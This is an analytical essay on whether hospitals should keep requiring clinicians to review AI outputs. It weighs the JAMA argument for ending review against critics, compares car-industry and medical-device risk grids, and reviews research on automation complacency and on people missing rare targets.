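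Emanuel and colleagues also rely on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that many participants in such studies had never used advanced generative AI. This inexperience may partly explain why AI-assisted doctors perform poorly. If so, training could reduce how often they wrongly override the AI, at least until its errors become too rare for any realistic reviewer to catch.

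The four acknowledge substantial limits to their argument, including that most of the evidence comes from simulations. Some studies since 2024 found doctors as good as AI or better, for example at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder, and AI models still behave unpredictably when researchers deliberately try to make them fail. Many tasks also cannot be separated from physical procedures that robots cannot yet perform alone. The four exempt radiology too, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists, as epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) explains. For now, their argument therefore does not support sending out AI-drafted X-ray reports without a doctor reading them first.

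Two of the four authors have a financial stake in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in JAMA have authors who profit from what they recommend. In *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, he writes that it is entirely possible that doctors worsen outcomes by overriding AI, but he considers debating future systems less useful than debating what to do in the clinic tomorrow.

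### Better answers and better care

In his reply, *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Sumant Ranji draws on medicine's long experience with quality improvement to argue that better performance on tasks doesn't necessarily lead to better care. He distinguishes processes, such as ordering the right test, from outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers. Hospitals have often improved a measured process without helping patients. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure. Most of the studies that Emanuel and colleagues cite measure processes, so this objection applies to them. It applies equally to a rule requiring human review, which is also a process that may or may not help patients.

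Tod Worner, an internist, sets a stricter standard in The Blaze's *AI doesn’t know you, but a good physician does* (2026), objecting that no cited study is a double-blind, placebo-controlled trial with hard clinical end points. Advice has no obvious placebo, but the demand for clinical end points is reasonable. Worner also quotes Emanuel's warning in *The Atlantic* that excessive caution "could hold untold numbers of Americans back from better health". This is again the argument that delay harms patients, and without outcome data nobody can say how much.

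Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book about AI in medicine, agrees that AI will often beat doctors when someone gives it a curated set of facts. He doubted whether it could get those facts from patients, who often don't know which details matter. He cited an Oxford experiment in which AI diagnosed cases much less accurately when laypeople described them than when it received a written clinical summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the laypeople were relaying someone else's symptoms, and might describe the worst headache of a patient's life as just a bad one. That is a fair criticism of the experiment, and the 461 visits involved real patients who chatted with the AI directly. Wachter now expects that AI will eventually be able to get the facts it needs from patients. He still disagrees with Emanuel and Baker-Butler about how much patients value what doctors provide beyond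 diagnosing and choosing treatments.

Doctors may also notice things that are never recorded. In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026), Jolene Ackerson, a consultant and former physician assistant, recalls intensive care patients whose scans and scores showed no change. She acted on a feeling that something was wrong, and believes each outcome would have been different if she hadn't. Such cases suggest that some overrides will be valuable even when the AI is very accurate. However, she doesn't report how often a similar feeling was mistaken, which also affects the value of acting on instinct.

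### Judgment and accountability

The American Medical Association (AMA) published its position within days of the JAMA essay. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that "physicians have to be in the loop" and questioned whether performing a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) assigns doctors five lasting responsibilities: preserving trust, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in practice, overseeing the use of technology and training the next generation.

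The framework is less absolute than Whyte's remark. It lets doctors help decide where human oversight "remains essential" and which responsibilities technology can safely support, and it doesn't require them to approve every output. It includes no evidence about the AI errors doctors catch or the correct outputs they wrongly override. A hospital could follow it and still let AI handle a narrow task alone, as long as doctors helped make that decision and monitored the results.

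Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but they still want doctors involved. In an October commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, quoted in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take. They say someone must answer for that choice, and that a doctor does so only by reasoning about the decision and having a stake in the result.

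Their argument affects how researchers should count wrongful overrides. Suppose a guideline recommends lowering an elderly patient's blood pressure, but the patient has fallen twice and fears another fall more than a stroke. A doctor who rejects the AI's guideline-based prescription may be right, yet a study that scores agreement with guidelines would count the decision as a wrongful override. Published comparisons may therefore overstate f for treatment decisions. This is much less of a problem when the task is to decide whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, because the answer doesn't depend on the patient's goals.

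A doctor who approves hundreds of drafts a day without thinking about them doesn't own those decisions in Parsons and Rodman's sense, though the law may still hold the doctor responsible. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recounts the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to sue a doctor for trusting an AI that was right the last 20 times. Parsons and Rodman's position supports careful human involvement in decisions that depend on a patient's values, but gives little support to routine approval of everything the AI produces.

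### Which requirements would fall

Emanuel argues that hospitals should drop human review, but only for tasks where AI alone performs better. He does not argue that all safety requirements should fall. He told Southwick that regulators still have to decide when systems are ready, that someone has to be responsible for their mistakes, and that AI needs testing in real clinics. He does want some barriers lowered, because he believes current regulation, liability and payment rules prevent those tests. Toro-Tobon also rejects relying on a reviewing clinician as a failsafe, but because this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. That objection points towards heavier duties for developers.

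Ending review makes it more important to measure the AI's error rate accurately. The reviewer in the table catches half of the errors and introduces errors into 2% of the correct outputs. Over 100,000 outputs, ending review would cut total errors from 2,480 to 1,000 if the AI's true error rate is 1%, but raise them from 5,840 to 8,000 if the true rate is 8%. The hospital would also lose the reviewers' corrections, which might have revealed the higher error rate. It would therefore need stronger evidence of the AI's accuracy before ending review, and independent checks on a sample of cases afterwards.

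The cost-of-delay argument, by contrast, supports accepting less evidence before release. Each argument is reasonable alone, but acting on both is risky because a regulator would approve a system whose error rate is uncertain and also remove the people most likely to notice if the estimate was wrong.

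## The case for setting requirements by consequence and reliance

Some researchers and regulators would set requirements by how much harm an error could cause and how much clinicians rely on the AI, rather than by its error rate. On this view, a hospital should change its rules when the system takes on a higher-stakes task or when clinicians stop checking its output, but not merely because a new version makes fewer errors.

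Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects to accuracy thresholds. One benchmark's developers had judged current AI models unsafe for use in scientific laboratories because the models identified no more than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that such a model can still make a laboratory safer. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards, the model spots 70%, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 6% of hazards (20% × 30%).

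That benefit disappears if the researcher starts to rely on the model. A researcher who stops looking and acts only on the model's warnings misses 30% of hazards, compared with 20% without AI, even though the model's accuracy has not changed. Radpour considers accepting wrong outputs uncritically the most dangerous situation.

### How car makers set safety levels

The car industry has a method for putting consequence and reliance into a rule. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, engineers rate each dangerous failure on three scales:

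- Severity runs from no injuries (S0) to life-threatening or fatal ones (S3).
- Exposure is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, from E0 to E4.
- Controllability is whether people can avert harm when the system fails, from generally controllable (C0) to difficult or impossible to control (C3). Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* specifies that this means control by the driver, not by the car's electronics.

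Together the ratings fix an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Below A, the maker needs only its ordinary quality management, abbreviated QM. Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* reproduces the full grid. For the most severe injuries, it reads:

| Exposure | Easily controllable (C1) | Intermediate (C2) | Hardly controllable (C3) |
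|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (lowest) | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 (highest) | B | C | D |

Suppose a fault in a steering aid could pull a car sideways at motorway speed. The crash could be fatal (S3), and cars spend much of their time on fast roads (E4). The steering aid needs level B if almost any driver could hold the car straight, and level D if hardly any driver could.

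The level determines how reliable the steering aid has to be, so how often it fails is not one of the ratings. The harm formula for medical AI can work the same way. Suppose a hospital will accept at most 10 undetected errors of some kind in 100,000 cases. If clinicians catch 90% of the AI's errors, an error rate of 0.1% is low enough. If they catch none, the error rate has to be 0.01%. Accuracy still matters because the AI has to meet the required error rate, but greater accuracy is not a reason to change the rule that sets it.

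Suppose an AI system drafts chest X-ray reports and occasionally leaves out a collapsed lung. The omission can kill, so its severity is S3. Assume for the moment that exposure is E4. As long as a radiologist examines every image fully, the omission is easy to catch and the system needs level B. If the radiologist gradually stops looking at the images and only proofreads the drafts, the omission becomes almost impossible to catch, and the same software needs level D.

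If the radiologist stopped looking because the latest version is so accurate, better accuracy has led to a stricter requirement, as advocates of stricter requirements predict. But the requirement rises only where radiologists have stopped checking. A hospital whose radiologists still read every image would stay at level B however accurate the AI became.

Exposure is harder to translate to a hospital. In the 12-hospital study, only 33 of 97,651 X-rays showed an urgent, unexpected pneumothorax. An engineer who counted only those images might choose E1, and the radiologist's lapse would then raise the system from QM to A instead of from B to D. Counting every serious finding that a draft could omit would give a higher exposure rating. The car standard gives no guidance on which count a hospital should use.

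### The regulators' grid for medical software

Medical regulators have a simpler grid. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published it in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). It crosses the seriousness of the patient's condition with the role of the software's output, and category IV has the greatest potential impact:

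| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely care is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. Software "treats or diagnoses" if its output leads to immediate or near-term action. It "drives" management if it guides the next test or treatment, and "informs" management if it does not lead to immediate or near-term action. Software that analyses brain images to choose a treatment for acute stroke falls in category IV. A program that helps a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat falls in category II, and one that stores old blood pressure readings falls in category I.

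Accuracy does not affect the category. A later supplement, IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), gives a practical reason for leaving accuracy out of risk estimates, which is that experts do not broadly agree on how to quantify the probability that software will fail. It therefore suggests setting that probability to 1, which means assuming the output is wrong and asking what would happen next.

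The 2014 document also largely leaves out reliance. It lists the user's dependence on the output and ability to detect errors as influences on patient safety, but bases the category only on the manufacturer's statement of intended use. Its definitions make some allowance for controllability. A condition counts as less serious partly because there is time to notice a bad recommendation, and software for laypeople with a serious condition moves up to the critical row if no professional supports them.

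Software that helps radiologists diagnose collapsed lungs would probably fall in category III, because it aids the diagnosis of a critical condition. If the radiologists stop checking its output, the software is in effect making the diagnosis, which is a category IV role. But it stays in category III unless the manufacturer changes the statement of intended use. Under the car standard's logic, the same lapse in checking could raise the level from B to D.

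The 2025 supplement partly closes this gap. It distinguishes software that acts alone, software that acts alone only on certain results, software that acts under supervision, and software whose output a clinician considers before deciding. It also covers whether users have enough time to review the basis for an output. However, IMDRF offers these as points to consider and does not assign categories based on them.

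### Licences and divided caseloads

Two proposals would change the kind of requirement as well as its level. In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (JAMA, spring 2026), Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel propose that the government license autonomous AI much as it licenses doctors. Bergman explained the licensing steps to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians.

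The AI would first have to match or beat the median score of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then work in the clinic like a doctor in residency, supervised by clinicians who reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a licence for a defined scope in that setting. The licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. It would last one or two years, with monitoring throughout. A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight would run the scheme.

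This framework uses accuracy, since the AI has to pass exams. But a high score doesn't entitle it to a wide scope, and the licence covers a particular use rather than the model in general. Bergman's reason is that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". Once all systems pass an exam set at the human median, the exam also can't separate good ones from better ones, so most of the protection would have to come from the supervised period and the renewals. However, if the supervising clinicians miss the AI's errors, its record from the supervised period will overstate its accuracy.

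An earlier licensing proposal by Eric Bressman and colleagues (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, November 2025) ties liability to reliance. According to Penn LDI's summary, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable when a system performed higher-risk functions or held a restricted licence, and developers would become liable as their systems gained autonomy. A developer that wanted doctors to stop checking its product would therefore become liable for the errors they no longer caught.

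Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol instead propose a framework in which AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. "Radiologists are stuck in the worst of both worlds", Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, because they are afraid to trust AI fully but rely on it too much to ignore it. The proposal follows a randomised study of 227 radiologists in which AI assistance did not improve accuracy on average.

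*Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal to divide the work according to the AI's confidence. The AI reads the cases on which it is confident, and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure themselves. One way to begin is to let AI rule out normal cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*.

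A product called ChestLink already reports some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), which argues that AI should be a teammate rather than an independent doctor, gives ChestLink's sensitivity as 99.9% and the share of normal X-rays it reports alone as 36.4%. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 X-rays, of which 2,000 are abnormal. At those rates, the AI would correctly clear 2,912 normal X-rays and wrongly clear 2 abnormal ones. Radiologists would read the remaining 7,086, of which about 28% would be abnormal, compared with 20% of the original 10,000.

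Dividing the work between the AI and radiologists makes reliance on the AI explicit. Nobody is supposed to check the images the AI clears, so a regulator can treat errors among them as uncontrollable from the start and require correspondingly strong evidence. Radiologists review the images where their work is more likely to matter. But every error among the cleared images is missed disease, and if sensitivity in that hospital were 99% instead of 99.9%, the AI would wrongly clear 20 abnormal images instead of 2. Choosing cases by confidence also makes the rule depend on accuracy again, because confidence is useful only if it predicts which outputs are right.

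### When extra rules backfire

Even a rule aimed at the right risk can do harm. The safety researcher René Amalberti argued in 2001 that almost totally safe transport systems gain little from more of the usual remedies, such as procedures, incident reports and proficiency checks. These systems seem to stop improving at around one disaster in ten million operations, and he argued that adding more measures beyond that point can backfire.

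Elvik and Voll (2014), in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, examined Amalberti's ideas using data from Norwegian railways. Accidents had become so rare that the railways turned to incident reports, which rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011. There were about 500 incidents for every accident, and Elvik and Voll could not tell whether the rise reflected more hazards, more alert staff or more reporting. They also found evidence that people adapt to reliable layers of protection, which can reduce safety margins. The railway data support his account of why very safe systems are hard to improve, but don't establish that extra rules made the trains more dangerous.

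Medicine provides a clearer example of a safety rule that creates a new risk. Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues (2005) report in *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care* that restrictions on blood donation cut the risk of transmitting HIV and hepatitis viruses tenfold. The restrictions also severely reduced the number of donors, which raised the risk that blood would be unavailable for patients in traumatic shock. Amalberti and colleagues also observe that the safer a system becomes, the more likely society is to demand that someone answer for each injury. Professionals then protect themselves by imposing constraints on their colleagues. Requirements can therefore increase as a system becomes safer, even when the remaining risk doesn't justify them.

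Most of medicine is far from the point at which Amalberti's 2001 warning applies. Amalberti and colleagues put the rate of fatal adverse events at almost 1 in 10,000 in surgery, and close to 1 in a million for healthy patients under anaesthesia. Whether medical AI is near that point depends on the task. Suppose a system has an error rate of 1% and its reviewers catch half of the errors. If 1 in 1,000 undetected errors is fatal, the system causes 5 deaths per million cases, and another layer of checks could easily do more harm than good. If 1 in 20 is fatal, it causes 250 deaths per million cases, and a good rule could still prevent many of them.

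### Measuring reliance in a clinic

Controllability is difficult to rate even in cars. Synopsys' *What is ASIL* asks whether "usually" avoiding an injury means 60% of the time or 90%. But SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) at least gives engineers worked examples for collisions caused by faults in a vehicle's motion control. A driver also feels the car pull to one side, whereas a radiologist gets no signal that a draft has left something out.

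Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, say that catching an AI's errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. The overseer also needs enough time. All of these vary within a single hospital. The same radiologist might easily catch an invented fracture in the morning but miss an omitted one at the end of a night shift. A single rating for the whole system would therefore be wrong much of the time.

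Errors may also be harder to control at the start than the B-to-D example implies. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed most of the planted errors. A regulator who accepted that result would rate such errors as hardly controllable even before physicians became complacent. The strict level would then apply from the first day, and growing trust could not raise it further.

Even where human review works at first, clinicians can come to rely more on the software after approval without any change to the software itself. A regulator could deal with this by measuring how often reviewers catch errors at each licence renewal, or by assuming from the start that nobody will check. The 2025 IMDRF supplement leans towards the second, more cautious option, recommending that risk be rated before counting any protective measures. But if a regulator gives no credit for human review, a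 hospital that keeps its radiologists attentive faces the same requirements as one that lets them skim, and has less reason to pay for their time.

The IMDRF grid also doesn't reward manufacturers for accuracy. A stroke program that is wrong in 2% of cases falls into the same category as one that is wrong in 0.1%, though competition for customers may still favor the better program. A manufacturer can, however, lower its program's category by rewording the intended use. In the critical row, a program that "informs" is two categories below one that "diagnoses", even if busy doctors treat the two outputs identically.

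A limit on undetected errors would restore some of the reward for improving accuracy. In the earlier example, a manufacturer that proved an error rate of 0.01% instead of 0.1% could sell hospitals its system without a review requirement. Consequence and reliance would still determine the limit.

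## Whether people catch fewer errors when automation is more reliable

A limit on undetected errors works only if someone knows how the detection rate, d, changes as the AI's error rate, p, falls. Advocates of stricter requirements expect d to drop steeply. To test this, researchers have to vary p, either by giving some people a more reliable machine than others or by making what people are looking for rarer. Most experiments on reliability have used simulated cockpits, and most on rarity have asked people to search for a target in an image.

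### Monitoring a simulated cockpit

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested 24 adults on a flight simulation. Each person tracked a moving target with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges for malfunctions. When the software missed a malfunction, the person had 10 seconds to notice it and press a key. Every 10-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some participants the software caught 14 of them (87.5%) in every block, and for others it caught 9 (56.25%). For the rest, it switched between these two rates every 10 minutes.

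People whose software kept switching caught more than 80% of its misses after the fourth block. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in the first block, but people whose software stayed the same caught significantly fewer misses in all 11 later blocks. Both groups had done about equally well when they watched the gauges without software.

The steady and the switching software had the same average reliability, about 72%, and differed only in consistency. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that reliable machines make people careless, although later writers often cite this line of research as evidence that they do. The two steady versions did differ in reliability, but the researchers found no significant difference in error detection between them, which they called somewhat surprising. With 24 people spread over four groups, they could easily have missed a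 real difference.

This experiment gives a reason to worry about a hospital's AI at any level of accuracy, because the AI usually behaves the same way from one update to the next. The experiment does not show that reviewers become less attentive when a good system replaces a mediocre one.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), a follow-up with 40 people, found that the gap between steady and switching automation opened after about 20 minutes. When people had nothing to do except watch the gauges, the problem disappeared, and they caught failures very efficiently however reliable the software was. A radiologist who spends a quiet hour checking drafts is closer to that condition than one who is also answering phone calls and supervising a trainee.

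Other cockpit experiments did find an effect of reliability itself. In one by May and colleagues, also from 1993, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they monitored by hand. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, tested automation with reliability closer to that of real aircraft systems. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft while monitoring displays for failures, and in one the automation failed only once in three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and people who reported more trust in the automation monitored it worse.

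People also kept getting worse at monitoring highly reliable systems as they gained experience with them. This matters in hospitals, where clinicians use the same software for years. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, report the same pattern, probably from the same two studies, so the paper adds little independent support. Both works also report that display complexity had a major influence, with worse monitoring on more demanding tasks. AI errors may therefore be harder to catch on a CT scan with hundreds of slices than on a single X-ray.

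One explanation for the decline is that people check automated advice more carefully after seeing it fail, and they see a more accurate AI fail less often. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews earlier experiments in which an aid diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system and eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. Between 21% and 75% of participants accepted it, usually without having checked it properly. The tendency to skip checks was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail. In the paper's own second experiment, failures changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did.

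### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The cockpit studies used software that watched gauges, whereas Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested professionals using an AI system that recommended decisions. He hired 181 recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. He knew the right answers because the applications came from an international survey that had tested the candidates' mathematics. He randomly gave the recruiters either no AI or an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. He told each group how accurate its AI was, though he described the perfect one as right in "more than 99%" of cases.

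Recruiters practiced on the first 12 applications and received feedback. The table gives approximate results for the other 32 and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

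Recruiters with the 85% AI did no better than those with the 75% AI, even though they got better advice. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision, the group with the weaker AI did better, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). The groups differed much more clearly in the time they spent.

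Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those whose AI was 75% accurate spent 10 seconds longer. Dell'Acqua concludes that good AI leads people to "fall asleep at the wheel", but an equally good description of the result is that the less accurate AI made people work harder than they would have alone.

The figures also imply how many AI errors the recruiters corrected. With the weaker AI, about 25 of every 100 recommendations were wrong, and recruiters reversed 47 of the 100. About 75 of their final decisions were correct, so they must have reversed about 24 wrong recommendations and 23 right ones. With the better AI, 15 of every 100 recommendations were wrong, and the same arithmetic gives about 8 wrong ones reversed and 18 right ones.

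On these figures, the share of AI errors that recruiters caught fell from about 95% to 52%, and the errors they missed rose from about 1 to 7 per 100 applications. Advocates of stricter requirements fear this outcome. Total mistakes hardly changed, though, because recruiters also overrode fewer correct recommendations.

However, the 95% figure is hard to believe. Recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time, and the AI's errors were mostly on close calls, where people should also struggle. Even if recruiters had ignored the weaker AI completely, they should have agreed with it about 61% of the time because both were often right, but they agreed only 53% of the time. If they had caught 70% of its errors instead of 95%, they would have missed 7 or 8 errors per 100 cases, about the same as with the better AI. The drop in detection may well be real, but its size is very uncertain.

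The economist Jason Collins raises a different doubt in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). The two groups read different descriptions of the AI as well as different accuracy figures. One group read that the AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other read that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Collins suspects that this wording mattered more than the figures, and he expects the differences in time and effort to be easier to reproduce than the difference in accuracy. If he is right, a hospital could influence how carefully clinicians check an AI by describing it differently.

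The effect also appeared among recruiters with more hiring experience. They accounted for almost all of the benefit from the weaker AI but added less with the 85% accurate one. With the perfect AI, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters because they overrode it more.

### When the target is rare

As an AI improves, its errors become rarer. People searching for a target tend to miss it more often when it is rare. This tendency, called the prevalence effect, suggests that the rarity of errors could by itself lower the share of them that reviewers catch. Naito relies on this effect to argue that verifying AI output can take more effort as the output becomes more accurate.

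In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers searching cluttered images for a tool missed more tools when tools were rarer, even though the rare tools were no harder to see. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

The effect also occurs with medical images. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. In one experiment, researchers told 57 students before each block of 80 images whether 10%, 50% or 90% of the cells in it were cancerous. When 10% were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. They missed a smaller share as cancerous cells became more common, but raised more false alarms.

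The pattern of false alarms suggests that rarity changes how willing people are to report a target, as well as how carefully they look. If reviewers of AI drafts behave the same way, then as AI errors become rarer, they will miss a larger share of the errors but wrongly override a smaller share of the correct outputs. Reviewing a very accurate AI would then do less harm than the calculation implies, because it assumes a fixed rate of wrongful overrides.

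Adding reviewers may not help. Epping and colleagues combined the judgments of seven students by majority vote. This generally reduced errors, but when 10% of cells were cancerous, the group missed even more of them than a typical individual did. If each person is more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell, the majority usually misses it too. A hospital could instead act whenever any reviewer raised a concern. If three reviewers each missed 51% of cancerous cells independently, all three would miss only about 13%. In practice, they would all miss more than that because the rarity of cancerous cells biases them in the same direction. The rule would also produce more false alarms.

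How often people miss a target depends partly on how common it is in the examples they get feedback on, as well as in the images they are judging. In a field experiment on a crowdsourcing platform for medical images, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% among the images that needed labels, but varied it among separate practice images for which workers learned the right answer. When half of the practice images showed cancer, workers missed fewer cancerous cells in the images that needed labels.

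At least one experiment has found the effect among radiologists in a working clinic, not just among students and online workers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast-screening practice over several months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists from the practice read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

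An earlier study by Gur and colleagues (2003) seems to conflict with this. It varied the share of abnormal chest images between 2% and 28% and found no significant change in readers' accuracy. But it measured how well readers could separate abnormal images from normal ones across all possible thresholds for calling an image abnormal. A reader who becomes more reluctant to report a finding will miss more disease without doing worse on that measure. The share of abnormal images also varied over a much narrower range than in the mammogram study.

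None of these experiments asked people to look for an AI's mistakes. Radiologists reading mammograms know that their task is to find cancer, whereas those checking a draft report start with an answer. That answer could make the search easier by directing them to the right place, or harder by making it seem that nothing is left to find.

### Accuracy and degree of automation

The degree of automation depends on how many stages of a task a machine takes over and how much of each stage it does. A program that marks a suspicious area on an X-ray has a low degree of automation, one that drafts the diagnosis has a higher degree, and one that sends out the report has a higher degree still. All three could use the same model and have the same error rate, but people in this debate often cite research on the degree of automation as if it were about accuracy.

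*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2014 meta-analysis of earlier experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. As the degree of automation rose, workload fell and routine performance improved, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed and they had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

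The experiment by Griffiths and colleagues shows why this isn't evidence about accuracy. They asked 204 students to direct simulated air traffic. For half the students, software highlighted pairs of aircraft that might come too close, and the student decided what to do. For the other half, the software moved the aircraft apart by itself. Both versions failed on the same 6 of 30 conflicts, so both were 80% reliable. Students with the less automated version resolved the missed conflicts faster. Since reliability was equal, only the division of work can explain the difference.

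The same experiment complicates Bailey's finding about trust, because students resolved a larger share of the conflicts the automation missed when they trusted it more than they did on average. Trust may help in some tasks, perhaps because people who understand what the software does can focus on other things.

Researchers also disagree about whether the lumberjack effect holds outside the laboratory. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning did not find the effect among professional operators in a nuclear power plant simulator, and questioned whether results from simpler tasks apply to complex work. Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the nuclear study had not properly tested the effect. The evidence on complacency is mixed even in the laboratory. Manzey and colleagues gave 56 engineering students either one of three aids for managing faults in a life-support system or no aid.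 Students had trouble resuming manual control only after using the most automated aid, but all three aids produced similar levels of complacency.

The safest way for a hospital to use this research is to treat a change in the system's role separately from a change in its accuracy. If software that used to flag images starts drafting reports, reviewers may catch fewer of its errors, so more errors could reach patients even if the software makes as many as before.

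### Whether undetected errors rise or fall

A lower detection rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are doing anything wrong. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who knows how often the AI errs and keeps checking only as long as another minute is worth the time. In his example, an error takes five minutes to find on average. It costs 10 minutes to repair if the worker finds it, and 600 minutes if it gets through. Each minute of checking has about a one-in-five chance of finding an error that is there, and finding one saves 590 minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile until the chance that the output still contains an undetected error falls to

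5 ÷ 590 ≈ 0.85%

This stopping point does not depend on the AI's initial accuracy. The worker catches 92% of the errors if the AI errs in 10% of cases and 58% if it errs in 2%, so either way 0.85% of outputs contain an uncaught error. A more accurate AI saves time but doesn't make the work safer until its error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point the worker stops checking.

If reviewers know the error rate and balance time against harm in this way, undetected errors should stay level or fall as the AI improves. A rise in the experiments therefore suggests that reviewers trust the AI too much, or that their attention has slipped further than they would choose. In Lijo's model, a worker who believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does can let through ten times as many errors.

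Lijo tested this on AI reviewers rather than people, using AI-drafted briefs with figures from company filings. When he gave the reviewer an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. Wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer had the true rate. This supports the logic of the model, but is only weak evidence about radiologists, whose attention can fail even when they know the error rate.

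People miss more errors in total if the share they miss grows by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks. The table shows whether this happened in the experiments with usable figures, scaled to 1,000 cases. For Wolfe and Evans, "errors" means the tools or cancers people were searching for.

| Experiment | Errors present | Share missed | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers | 500, then 10 | 7%, then 30% | 35, then 3 |
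| Evans and colleagues, radiologists | 500, then about 10 or fewer | 12%, then 30% | 60, then about 3 or fewer |
| Dell’Acqua, recruiters | 250, then 150 | 5%, then 48% | 14, then 72 |

In the two search experiments, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, but the number missed fell by more than 90% because there were so many fewer to find. The drop from 500 to 10 is much larger than most software updates would produce, but the number missed also fell over a smaller step in Wolfe's experiment. When tools went from one image in ten to one in a hundred, the share missed nearly doubled while the number of tools fell tenfold. Within the range tested, rarity alone did not cancel the benefit of having fewer targets.

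The 1992 cockpit experiment also suggests that fewer errors go undetected when automation is more reliable. The more reliable of the two steady programs missed 2 malfunctions per block instead of 7. If people caught the same share of malfunctions with both programs, as the lack of a significant difference suggests, the number that went undetected fell by 71%. Bailey's work is the best reason to doubt that this decline would continue at much higher reliability, because it found that monitoring became severely impaired there. But if failures were rare enough, fewer would go undetected even if people caught none of them.

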